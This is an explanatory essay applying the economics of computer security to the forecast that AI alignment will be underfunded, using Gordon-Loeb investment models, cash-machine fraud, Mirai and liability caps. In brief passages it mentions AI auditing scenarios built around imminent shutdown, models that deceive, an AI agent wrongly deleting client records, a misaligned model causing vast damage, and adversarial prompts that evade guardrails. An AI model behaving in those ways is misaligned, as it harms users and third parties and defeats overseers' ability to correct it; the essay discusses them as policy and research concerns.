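# Security economics and the forecast that AI alignment will be underfunded

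## What it means to underinvest in a problem that is never finished

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment investment includes the staff, computing power and money that developers devote to this work, and the time they lose when they hold a model back to test it further. Much of the work is routine. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a procedure called automated auditing in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One model puts the model under test through scenarios, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to make it misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. Someone has to fund those runs, fix the problems they reveal, and repeat the process for each new model.

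Economists of information security have long argued that firms spend too little on protecting computer systems. Other people bear much of the harm from a breach, buyers cannot judge how secure a product is, and the law seldom makes the firm pay in full. If alignment also needs funding every year, the same forces might keep spending on it too low for as long as anyone builds AI systems. Whether that forecast is sound depends a good deal on what "too low" means.

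### Measuring "too little"

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. *Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund primer by Helbling, gives the traditional example of a polluter who counts the direct costs of production but ignores the neighbours' health bills and the lost tourism. An AI system can also impose external costs. Suppose a company's AI agent wrongly deletes client records. The model's developer may lose a customer and pay some compensation, which is its private loss. Any uncompensated loss to the clients, who never dealt with the developer, is external.

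Benefits spill over too. A published method for detecting deceptive models is close to a public good, which many can use at once and nobody can easily be kept from using. The developer that paid for the research gets part of the benefit, and its rivals get the rest for free. Helbling notes that the market may not supply a public good at all when its private benefit is small and its private cost is large.

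The social optimum is the level of spending at which one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. Underinvestment is spending below that level. Suppose a developer's model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year without alignment work, and the developer would pay for a quarter of any harm. The developer can buy alignment work in steps of $10 million a year. These figures are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which the cheapest and most useful work comes first.

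| $10 million step | Harm prevented, counting everyone | Part the developer would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| First | $40 million | $10 million |
| Second | $24 million | $6 million |
| Third | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| Fourth | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Fifth | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Sixth | $3 million | $0.75 million |

The best level of spending for society is $40 million a year, because the fourth step just pays for itself. The developer spends only $10 million, since only the first step pays for itself from the developer's point of view. The $30 million shortfall leaves undone work that would have prevented $48 million of harm. Even at the optimum, $12 million of expected harm remains, because removing it would cost more than the harm itself.

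If a more capable model doubles every figure for harm, the optimum rises to $50 million. The developer still bears only a quarter of the harm, but it now finds the second step worth buying, so it spends $20 million. It can truthfully say that it has doubled its alignment budget, but the shortfall is still $30 million.

A spending ratio, like a spending total, does not show how much harm the next dollar would prevent. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, puts investment in AI capabilities at about 100 times the investment in alignment, and gives the imbalance as one reason to expect disaster. But if nobody knew how to use another dollar for alignment work, even a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would not be evidence of underinvestment. Equal spending would still be too little if another dollar would prevent two dollars of harm.

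Not every externality produces a gap. As Helbling recounts, the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people who are harmed can sometimes reach an efficient result by bargaining with whoever harms them. That requires clear property rights, bargaining that takes little time or money, and no party knowing more than the other. A bank that licenses a model might come fairly close to meeting those conditions when it negotiates a contract. The bank's customers are much further from meeting them, and the general public has no part in the negotiation.

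### Why some writers think alignment never ends

A managed problem is one that is never finished and needs recurring effort to keep its harm acceptable. Several writers, not all of them pessimists, put alignment in this class. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares it with aviation safety. There is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections for metal fatigue, and everybody moves on to the next fault. Decker expects AI developers to work the same way and to succeed, since in his view the same techniques make a model both capable and aligned.

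The computer scientist Boaz Barak prefers the comparison with computer security. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that no single insight will solve the problem and that developers will need defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as using several independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others still work. Even a known remedy takes years to spread. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

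Security also supplies the most formal argument that the problem is permanent. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning an input written to make a model break its rules. Developers can add a rule for each attack they discover, but some other attack will always remain. Vassilev therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The proof covers only attacks from outside the model, so it does not show that a model's own tendency to pursue the wrong goals is equally incurable. It also does not establish how much the constant search must cost.

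What people want from a model changes as laws, customs and uses change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a study of how language models can go on learning, argues that a single round of alignment training on a fixed set of human preferences is therefore no longer enough. At every update, the developer again has to satisfy current preferences while preserving the good behaviour that earlier training produced, so the training objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the older, aligned versions.

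In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) goes furthest, calling talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake. LaCroix argues that misalignment has three sources: objectives that capture people's real aims badly, people's limited knowledge of what a system is doing, and conflicts among the people it affects. Progress on one can set back another. For example, consulting more groups makes it harder to write down a single objective. Part of LaCroix's conclusion follows from a broad definition of misalignment that includes disagreement between human groups, since politics never ends. That part of the argument is weaker under the narrower definition, which covers only developers and users, but bad objectives and poor information remain problems.

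### The case for a lasting solution

Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on automated audits over six months of 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one worrying class of behaviour. He acknowledges that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what today's models produce. They may not be able to do so with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He argues that people only need to build one model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they have good reason to trust. They can check its work because it is in their own field, and it can then work out how to align a superintelligence. *How hard a problem is alignment* also treats alignment as a job with an end, and gives a guess that the field has done 10 to 20 percent of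 it.

Barak doubts the handover to an automated researcher because he expects no clear interval between the arrival of an expert AI researcher and the wide use of powerful AI agents. Safeguards would therefore have to be in place and funded before the automated researcher had finished its work. A reader commenting on Leike's essay raises the further objection that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

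If the handover works anyway, people could still disagree about whether alignment has been solved or is merely being managed by a machine. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to a marriage, which couples maintain and never complete, and a commenter replies that a system able to maintain alignment would count as a solution. *Non-termination* rejects that use of the word, but concedes that durable alignment needing no further adaptation would count against its thesis. The choice of word hardly matters for spending, which depends on whether people must keep paying and how much. An automated researcher that kept later models aligned for a trivial sum would turn a recurring cost into nearly a one-off.

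### What permanence changes

Public health has both kinds of cost. Once smallpox was eradicated, countries could stop vaccinating against it. A country that has eliminated measles only within its borders must keep vaccinating, because the disease can return from abroad.

A one-off cost needs only one willing payer. *How hard a problem is alignment* uses the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money, as a yardstick. If that sum would finish alignment, a government or a few very rich donors could pay it while concern was high, and AI developers' weak reasons to pay it themselves would not matter.

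In another invented example, the cost instead begins at $2 billion a year and rises by half with each yearly generation of models. The annual bill is about $10 billion in the fifth year and about $77 billion in the tenth. Total spending passes the price of Apollo during the tenth year, and the bills continue after that.

Growing costs are the main difficulty in funding a problem that is never finished. A $50 billion endowment earning 4 percent a year after inflation could cover a flat $2 billion a year forever. The endowment required is the annual cost divided by the difference between the rate of return and the cost's growth rate, so it doubles to $100 billion if costs grow at 2 percent a year, and no finite endowment is large enough if they grow at 4 percent or more indefinitely.

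There are reasons to expect the cost of alignment to grow, but none of them implies a rate. LaCroix proposes that alignment becomes harder as models become more general, as people use them in more settings, and as the people they affect become more diverse. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and it concerns difficulty rather than spending. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times, which would make safety spending rise in step with the industry's total computing. However, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that models now learn a good deal about human values from their training text, which in theory leaves less for developers to instil by trial and error.

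Someone with a continuing reason to pay has to cover a recurring cost. For much of alignment, that is the developer. Outsiders can pay for research, but the developer controls the training runs and decides when to release a model. In the worked example, a donor who gave the developer $30 million for extra alignment work would close the gap for one year. The following January, the developer would again find only the first step in the table worth paying for.

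A managed problem can still receive enough investment. Aviation safety is a managed problem, and Barak puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial flight at about one in 16 million flights. Passengers, crews and airlines all have strong and lasting reasons to want aircraft to land safely. Spending on a managed problem depends on whether the people who control the budget have similarly strong and lasting reasons to want it managed well.

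### The forecast as three premises

The forecast that alignment will stay underfunded depends on three premises all being true: computer security is underfunded, the causes of that shortfall also apply to alignment, and nothing corrects those causes over time. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 percent.

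The claim about security goes back to a founding paper of 2001 by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, and economists have since used a standard investment formula to estimate the size of the shortfall. Practitioners often say much the same. *Security Mindset*, whose author has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, reports that support from an organisation's leaders was the most reliable predictor of how many security defects its software had. The essay describes many breaches as simply an externality and gives the example of the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price recovered quickly. The example is good evidence that a firm's private loss can be small, but underinvestment also requires that more spending would have been worth its cost, which the example does not establish.

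*Security Mindset* also applies this worry to alignment, arguing that organisations will build advanced AI and will get the alignment their incentives reward. The general point is hard to dispute, but the size of the effect depends on facts specific to AI. If the developer in the worked example paid for half of the harm instead of a quarter, it would buy two steps instead of one, and the shortfall would drop to $20 million. If it paid for all of the harm, there would be no shortfall. The effect also depends on whether buyers can tell a well-aligned model from a poorly aligned one. If they cannot, economists would expect a lemons market, in which good products cannot earn a higher price and sellers withdraw them. If Decker is right that an aligned model is simply a capable one, buyers will notice the difference and pay for it. Even if the comparison with security fails, alignment might be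 underfunded for other reasons.

The permanence of the alignment problem matters most to the premise that nothing corrects the causes of underinvestment. A problem that returns every year gives courts, insurers, regulators and customers repeated chances to change what developers pay for, so the forecast holds only if they repeatedly fail or act late. Barak grants that people will spend more on safety as they put AI to more critical uses, but he thinks markets and institutions will probably adapt more slowly than the technology changes. Deaths per passenger-kilometre in aviation took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, and Barak does not believe AI developers have that long.

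## The case that computer security is chronically underfunded

Engineers long treated insecurity as a technical problem that better encryption, firewalls and testing would solve. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives do at least as much damage as technical flaws, because the people who could protect a system are often not the people who suffer when it fails. Anderson and Moore reviewed the later research in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), published in *Science*. Their case rests on five forces. Each can lead a firm to spend less on security than would be best for society, or to spend on the wrong things, but only under certain conditions.

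### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

By the early 1990s, bank customers in the United States and Britain were finding cash withdrawals on their statements that they had not made. In the United States, the bank usually paid. Dorothy Judd had sued Citibank over several such withdrawals, and the judge rejected the bank's claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove it. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks faced no such rule, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or had been robbed by a friend or relative.

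American banks paid for the fraud, yet they spent less than British banks on preventing it. *Liability and Computer Security* (Anderson, 1994) reports that British banks managed PINs with hardware security modules, each in effect a PC in a safe, while most American banks just encrypted PINs in software. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 processing centres had installed a module by late 1990. False claims by customers cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, too little to justify a serious security programme. In riskier places such as New York, banks put cameras on cash machines to settle disputes.

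Anderson concluded that British banks bought security modules mainly to win disputes, because a banker could point to the module and tell a customer or a judge that nobody on the staff could have learned the PIN. Norwegian banks spent millions on giving every customer a smartcard and were just as confident in their security. But a thief in Trondheim used stolen cards to take 18,000 kroner when the card limits should have stopped him at 11,000.

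Britain still had more fraud, and most of it needed no codebreaking. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect its own employees to steal a card and PIN about twice every working day. Staff knew the bank would dismiss customers' complaints, so thieves among them had little to fear and everyone else had little reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the losses. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns. When employees stole cards, they usually withdrew money near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign the customer had been careless.

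In June 1992, the minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. After pressure from a lawsuit, the official figure rose to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) describes a case in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds.

Anderson advised the customers who were suing. He relied on victims' statements and interviews with former bank staff and criminals, not on comparable national fraud totals, so the comparison is better evidence of how the incentive worked than of how much difference it made. It is also poor evidence of low budgets, because the careless banks spent more. They had little reason to spend it on measures that stopped theft, such as checks on their own employees. When a firm does not bear the losses, its total spending falls only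 if protection has no other use to it. A firm can spend heavily on security equipment that helps it win disputes or satisfy auditors and still be poorly protected.

### Machines that harm someone else

A person may be happy to pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their computer, but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson took this example from the economist Hal Varian, who wrote in 2000 about denial-of-service attacks, in which a criminal takes control of many machines and uses them to overwhelm one target with traffic. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution.

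The Mirai attacks of 2016 showed how large those consequences could be. Mirai was malicious software that infected cheap devices such as internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it worked. Each infected device searched the internet for others like it and tried to log in with ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. Many manufacturers had shipped their devices with standard passwords, so this often worked. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

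On 21 September 2016, these devices flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average for attacks on his site. The hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1,000 gigabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. A month later, Mirai hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting game servers, and that the other companies were affected only because they used Dyn.

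Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 percent of the infections, while half of the targets were in the United States. The two sides could not bargain their way out of the externality, as Coase thought parties sometimes could. A household in Brazil did not know its camera was attacking anyone, and Netflix had no way to pay that household for a better password. The manufacturer also lost little. In their *Security Engineering* course at the University of Edinburgh, Woods and Li give students two explanations of how Mirai infected so many devices. The technical one is that the devices had default passwords, and the economic one is that manufacturers made more money by shipping them that way.

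A different random password on each device would have defeated Mirai's original method, probably at little cost. This makes Mirai a better example of underinvestment than most breaches, where it is often unclear what would have prevented the loss or how much prevention would have cost. But random passwords would not have ended such attacks. Antonakakis and colleagues call these passwords a first step and expect attackers to move on to flaws in the devices' software.

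Externalities can also keep firms from adopting better technology. Engineers have designed more secure versions of the systems that look up internet addresses and route traffic, but a firm that adopts them gains little until many others do the same. Anderson and Moore contrast these with SSH and IPsec, two methods of protecting connections between computers. These spread one firm at a time because each firm that installed them got an immediate benefit inside its own network, whether or not it cared that outsiders benefited too.

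An externality lowers a firm's security spending when the firm's share of the benefit from the next useful measure is less than the measure's cost. Electricity supply may be such a case. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), notes that a long power cut costs society far more than it costs the power company in lost sales, and he expects power companies to underinvest in preventing such failures.

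### When buyers cannot judge quality

Sellers may also neglect security when the buyer bears the whole loss. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the example of used cars. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will offer $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. The good cars stay off the market even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for them if they could have identified them.

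Software buyers are in a similar position. Suppose, with invented figures, that better security adds $20 to the cost of each copy of a program and saves each buyer $50 in expected losses. If buyers could see the difference, they would pay up to $50 more, and the vendor would gladly do the work. If they can't, the secure program sells for the same price as the insecure one, and the careful vendor earns $20 less per copy. Anderson recalls in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that when the antivirus market took off in the 1990s, people bought the $10 product rather than the $20 one.

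A used-car dealer knows which cars are lemons, but Anderson and Moore point out in a longer version of their survey that software vendors often do not know how secure their own products are. Even an honest vendor may therefore be unable to give customers reliable information about a product's security.

Independent testing is the obvious remedy, but its reliability depends on who pays the tester. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products that it intended to rely on. A European scheme, and later one called the Common Criteria, had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory instead, so vendors could shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about six disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found all the results unsatisfactory. Certificates for websites had a similar problem, because dishonest companies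 had the most to gain from looking trustworthy. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3 percent of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those with a certificate from one large provider.

Sellers have less reason to invest in quality when buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it or soon afterwards. A seller can still charge more for better work if it offers a convincing guarantee or if the product's failures are quick and easy to trace. The effect on total spending is less certain, because frightened buyers may pay a great deal for products that do not work. Moore argues that poor information does not by itself show that society spends too little on security, only that it probably spends on the wrong defences.

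Better information for buyers would also have done little to stop Mirai, because a security rating on a camera's box would have mattered only to buyers who cared whether their camera was used to attack strangers.

### Shipping first and fixing later

Security consultants often complained that a client wanted only as much protection as a consultant could add in one week for $10,000. Anderson thought such clients were often being rational. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. People wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and users chose Windows because it had the most programs. The first copy of a program may cost millions, but further copies cost almost nothing, so a firm with many customers has a large advantage over a firm with few. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant seller.

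Switching costs then protect the winner. In one of the textbook's examples, a company has paid $15,000 for Microsoft Office, at $150 for each of its 100 staff. To switch to a free program, it would have to convert its files and retrain its staff. If that would cost more than $15,000, the company stays with Office, and Microsoft can raise the price. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian showed that a software company is worth the total cost its customers would face in switching away.

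That result lets us roughly estimate what a vendor loses by delaying a release. Suppose 10,000 companies will each face $15,000 in switching costs once they have chosen a program. Together they are worth $150 million to the vendor that signs them up. If three more months of security testing let a faster rival take a fifth of them, the careful vendor loses $30 million on top of the cost of the testing. Anderson sums up vendors' usual policy as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

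The vendor of a platform such as an operating system also has to attract developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had controls on what each program could do, but most programs ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

Fixing the flaws later is hard. Anderson imagined a large product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours can expect to find about 10,000, but there is only about a 1 percent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would require about 100 million hours.) Instead of hunting for bugs one at a time, the defender might remove a whole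 class of them with a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. However, Anderson doubted that vendors would choose a small, strict core, because it would make programs harder to write and put off the developers they needed.

Vendors often spend more on security once they dominate their market. Moore observes that Microsoft invested heavily in the security of Windows and accepted significant delays to Windows Vista even though it faced no threat of liability, but its dominant position may have made this easier to afford. Anderson and Moore are more skeptical of such late spending because they think dominant vendors use security to lock customers in. Some printers, for example, used cryptographic checks to detect a competitor's toner cartridge, then quietly lowered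 the print quality.

Competition to be first lowers security spending when customers who join a rival seldom come back and early flaws do not drive customers away. If a flaw does little harm before the vendor repairs it, people may still be better off getting the product a year sooner. The case that vendors underinvest is much stronger when the early harm is large, falls on others or cannot be undone.

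### Passing the loss to someone else

Anderson describes how firms avoid liability. Software companies offer to send a technician to install each upgrade for a substantial fee. Most customers install it themselves to save money, and so lose much of their ability to sue if their files are damaged. Companies that write custom software have the client sign off on every small change, which makes it harder to sue later. Laws on digital signatures moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the person whose signature was forged.

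Legal scholars would instead place liability on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. For a flaw in a program, that is often the vendor, which can fix the code once for everyone. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that vendors had so far succeeded in passing most of the risk to others, and Moore found much the same in 2010.

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore recounts how in 2024 he paid a fraudulent PayPal request for $789.99 after a misunderstanding with his wife about whether she had bought something. He opened a dispute the next evening. PayPal closed it 18 minutes later, saying he had authorised the payment, and advised him to contact the seller. The money did not leave his bank until more than a day after that, but PayPal never suggested in its messages that he ask the bank to stop the payment. PayPal was well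 placed to prevent the loss, since it had let the fraudster open an account and send the request, but it did not have to cover the loss.

Moore then sorted the crimes reported to the FBI by who usually bears the loss. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they are usually not. Banks have invested heavily in countering phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords. Victims filed almost 299,000 reports of it, but the average loss was only about $63. Banks are usually not liable for business email compromise, in which a criminal persuades a company to pay a false invoice, and the average loss was about $137,000.

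The gap between the two totals probably exaggerates the effect of liability. A customer whose bank has refunded a theft has less reason to report the loss to the FBI. A payment that a company's own staff approved may be harder to recognise as fraud than one made with a stolen card. Moore also believes criminals have moved towards the crimes banks are not trying to stop. If so, making banks liable for those crimes would send some criminals elsewhere, and total losses would fall by less than the figures suggest.

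Passing on a loss reduces spending on prevention when the firm that could most cheaply prevent the harm can shift the cost to people who do not see the risk, cannot refuse the terms and can do little to protect themselves. British bank customers met all three conditions. Few knew how cash machines failed until they lost money, and changing banks would not have helped much, because the other banks also denied that their machines could be at fault. If customers understood the risk and could easily switch, a firm that refused to cover losses would have to lower its price or improve its security to keep them.

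## How large the shortfall is in the standard security investment model

The incentives that Anderson and Moore described could leave a security budget slightly too small or close to zero. To tell which, we need a formula for how much risk each dollar removes. The usual starting point is the single-firm model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They left out externalities and referred readers to Anderson's 2001 paper on that subject. In 2015, they worked with Lucyshyn and Zhou to add the losses of people outside the firm to the model.

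### The firm's own best budget

In the model, a firm decides how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. If it spends nothing extra, an attempted break-in will succeed with probability v, the vulnerability. The private loss, L, is what a breach would cost the firm multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. If a breach would cost $800,000 and the chance of an attempt is 50 percent, L is $400,000. Spending an extra z dollars lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from v to S(z, v), the breach probability.

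The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, the best budget z* satisfies

−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

where S_z is the change in the breach probability for each extra dollar. It is negative, because spending lowers the risk, and the minus sign turns it into a benefit. This is the same rule that defines the social optimum, except that L leaves out everyone but the firm.

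Getting a dollar figure from the rule requires a particular curve for S. Gordon and Loeb's first family of curves, class I, is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001 and β is 1, the first $100,000 halves the breach probability, and halving it again takes another $200,000. With this curve, the rule becomes αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, and solving for z gives

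z* = ((v·α·β·L)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

The 2015 paper has an example with those values of α and β, a vulnerability of 0.64 and a private loss of $400,000. The product v·α·β·L is 2.56, its square root is 1.6, and the firm's best budget is $60,000. Spending that much lowers its expected loss from $256,000 to $160,000. A firm that spends the right amount for itself can therefore still suffer expensive breaches.

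The second family, class II, is S(z, v) = v^(αz+1). (Tsoy's model of AI development shares one functional form with Gordon and Loeb's.) Under class II, very vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. With the same α and L, the firm spends nothing when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe, and nothing when v is above about 0.7, because spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a business unit, where the news could leak through so many people that monitoring them all may not be worth the money.

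### The 37 percent ceiling

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. In class I the highest possible share is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 37 percent as β grows. The firm in the example spends 23 percent.

The proof assumes that the firm faces no new fixed costs. If it must first pay for something like a monitoring centre, the best share can be higher. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every curve on which more spending always lowers the risk, by less each time, and never quite to zero. Later mathematicians extended the result to many more curves. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, trace it to a property called log convexity, which means that each further dollar removes no larger a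 percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves for which the best budget exceeds Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. In his family of curves, a finite sum b buys complete protection, and spending a smaller amount z reduces the breach probability from v to v(1 − z/b)^k. As spending approaches b, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk. With k at 3, the best budget can be 44 percent of the expected loss, and as k falls towards 2 it approaches 50 percent. A breach probability of zero violates Gordon and Loeb's conditions, but Willemson could change the curve beyond the best budget so that it never reached zero, and the best budget would stay the same. If the curve may also be slightly less smooth than they required, k can fall towards 1 and the best budget can approach the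 entire expected loss. With k near 1, the curve is nearly a straight line, so a firm that gains from the first dollar also gains from almost every other dollar up to b.

The figure rises further when attackers respond to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker who decides whether a target is worth the effort. The defender's best budget can then be as high as L, and it can jump between "all in" and nothing as the vulnerability changes.

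Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) that the 37 percent rule does not always hold. There is also little evidence about which curve real defences follow. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured the class II curve over class I. The study compared only those two, so another curve might have fitted better than either.

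### Adding everyone else's losses

The ceiling applies to what a firm should spend in its own interest. To find the social optimum, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou replace L in the formula with the sum of private and external losses. The firm considers only its private loss, so it spends $60,000 however large the external losses are. In the table, the row where external losses equal private losses follows the 2015 example. The two rows below it are invented extensions that use the same parameters.

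| External losses, as a multiple of private losses | Best spending for society | Shortfall | Harm the missing money would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | 0% | $0 |
| 1 | $126,274 | 52% | $93,726 |
| 9 | $405,964 | 85% | $1.09 million |
| 99 | $1.5 million | 96% | $14.4 million |

A firm can underspend by a large percentage without causing a large social loss. When external losses equal private ones, the firm spends less than half of what it should, but closing the gap would cost $66,274 and prevent $93,726 of harm. The net gain is about $27,000, or 7 percent of the combined cost of harm and protection. When external losses are 99 times private ones, however, $1.44 million of extra spending would prevent $14.4 million of harm.

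The best level of spending also rises more slowly than the harm. When β is 1, it grows roughly with the square root of the harm. In the last row, total losses are 100 times the firm's own losses, but the best budget is only 25 times the firm's budget.

The shortfall also depends on how much the firm itself stands to lose. If its private loss were $40 million instead of $400,000, with an equal loss to outsiders, it would spend $1.5 million when the best level was $2.16 million, a shortfall of 31 percent instead of 52. In this version, the shortfall never drops below 29 percent, however high the stakes. The choice of curve matters about as much. Under class II, with the original figures, the firm spends about $30,000 when the best level is about $185,000, a shortfall of 84 percent. Estimating the shortfall therefore requires knowing how well protection works as well as how much harm falls on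 outsiders.

The security budget that is best for society can be as high as 37 percent of everyone's expected losses. Once external losses exceed about 1.72 times private losses, that limit is higher than the firm's entire expected loss. According to Krutilla and colleagues, two groups of economists think external losses this large are likely in practice. In the table, the best budget exceeds the firm's expected loss of $256,000 once external losses reach about four times private losses. Teaching such a firm more about its own risks could not bring its spending to the optimum, because it would have to spend more on protection than it could save.

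### When the first dollar does not pay

A firm can also have good reason to add no protection. In class I, the first dollar of spending saves the firm v·α·β·L dollars, and each later dollar saves less. If v·α·β·L is 1 or less, no amount of spending saves more than it costs.

In the running example, the firm spends nothing on protection when its private loss is $156,250 or less. Suppose a breach puts $800,000 at stake in total but the firm bears only $150,000 of it. The first dollar of protection would save society as a whole $5.12 but save the firm only 96 cents, so the firm spends nothing, even though the best budget for society is still $126,274.

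Gordon and Loeb count only spending beyond the protection a firm already has, so a firm that spends nothing in their model is adding no new protection. An AI developer in the same position might keep its existing safety tests but add no new ones. A small increase in its liability, such as raising its share of the loss from $100,000 to $150,000, would not change its budget, but raising that share from $150,000 to $400,000 would produce $60,000 of new spending.

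### A firm cannot lose more than it is worth

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages they owe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the idea to AI developers. Because their liability in effect stops at what they can pay, they have too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, and victims bear the losses the developers can't cover.

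The policy writer Dean Ball imagined a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, at a time when Anthropic was worth $800 billion. The arithmetic would be the same if a misaligned model did the damage without a criminal. Even if the law made the company liable for every dollar, the total harm would be 6.25 times the most it could lose. With that ratio, the optimum in the running example is $300,000. The firm spends a fifth of that, so the shortfall is 80 percent. As with external losses, the shortfall shrinks as the private stakes grow, here towards 60 percent. Only the ratios carry over to AI companies. The dollar amounts in the example are not estimates of the right budget for AI safety, which economists have calculated separately.

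Ball concluded that the company has "little incentive" to avoid such a disaster. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, replies that the incentive is large but smaller than it should be. Baker gives the $5 trillion event a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is $500 million. He assumes that the company would be bankrupt after losing $400 billion, since much of its market value is goodwill that it could not use to pay a judgment. Its own expected loss is therefore $40 million. On Baker's curve, every $20 million of safety spending cuts the risk to a tenth of its previous level. The company would spend $13.3 million, but the socially optimal amount is $35.2 million, a shortfall of 62 percent. In the running example, the same ratio of harm to ability to pay gives a shortfall of 87 percent.

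Company values change quickly. Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World's 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026). If all of that were available to pay damages, Ball's $5 trillion would be about 2.8 times what the company could lose, and the shortfall in the running example would drop from 80 percent to 64 percent. A developer with more to lose has more reason to be careful, but its models may also be more capable and more widely used, so they could do more harm.

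The cap matters only when the harm exceeds the company's value. Friedman's examples are Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $1.8 trillion could in principle pay for Katrina's damage, but a disaster on the scale of the pandemic would cost nearly nine times its value. For a disaster that large, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 84 percent.

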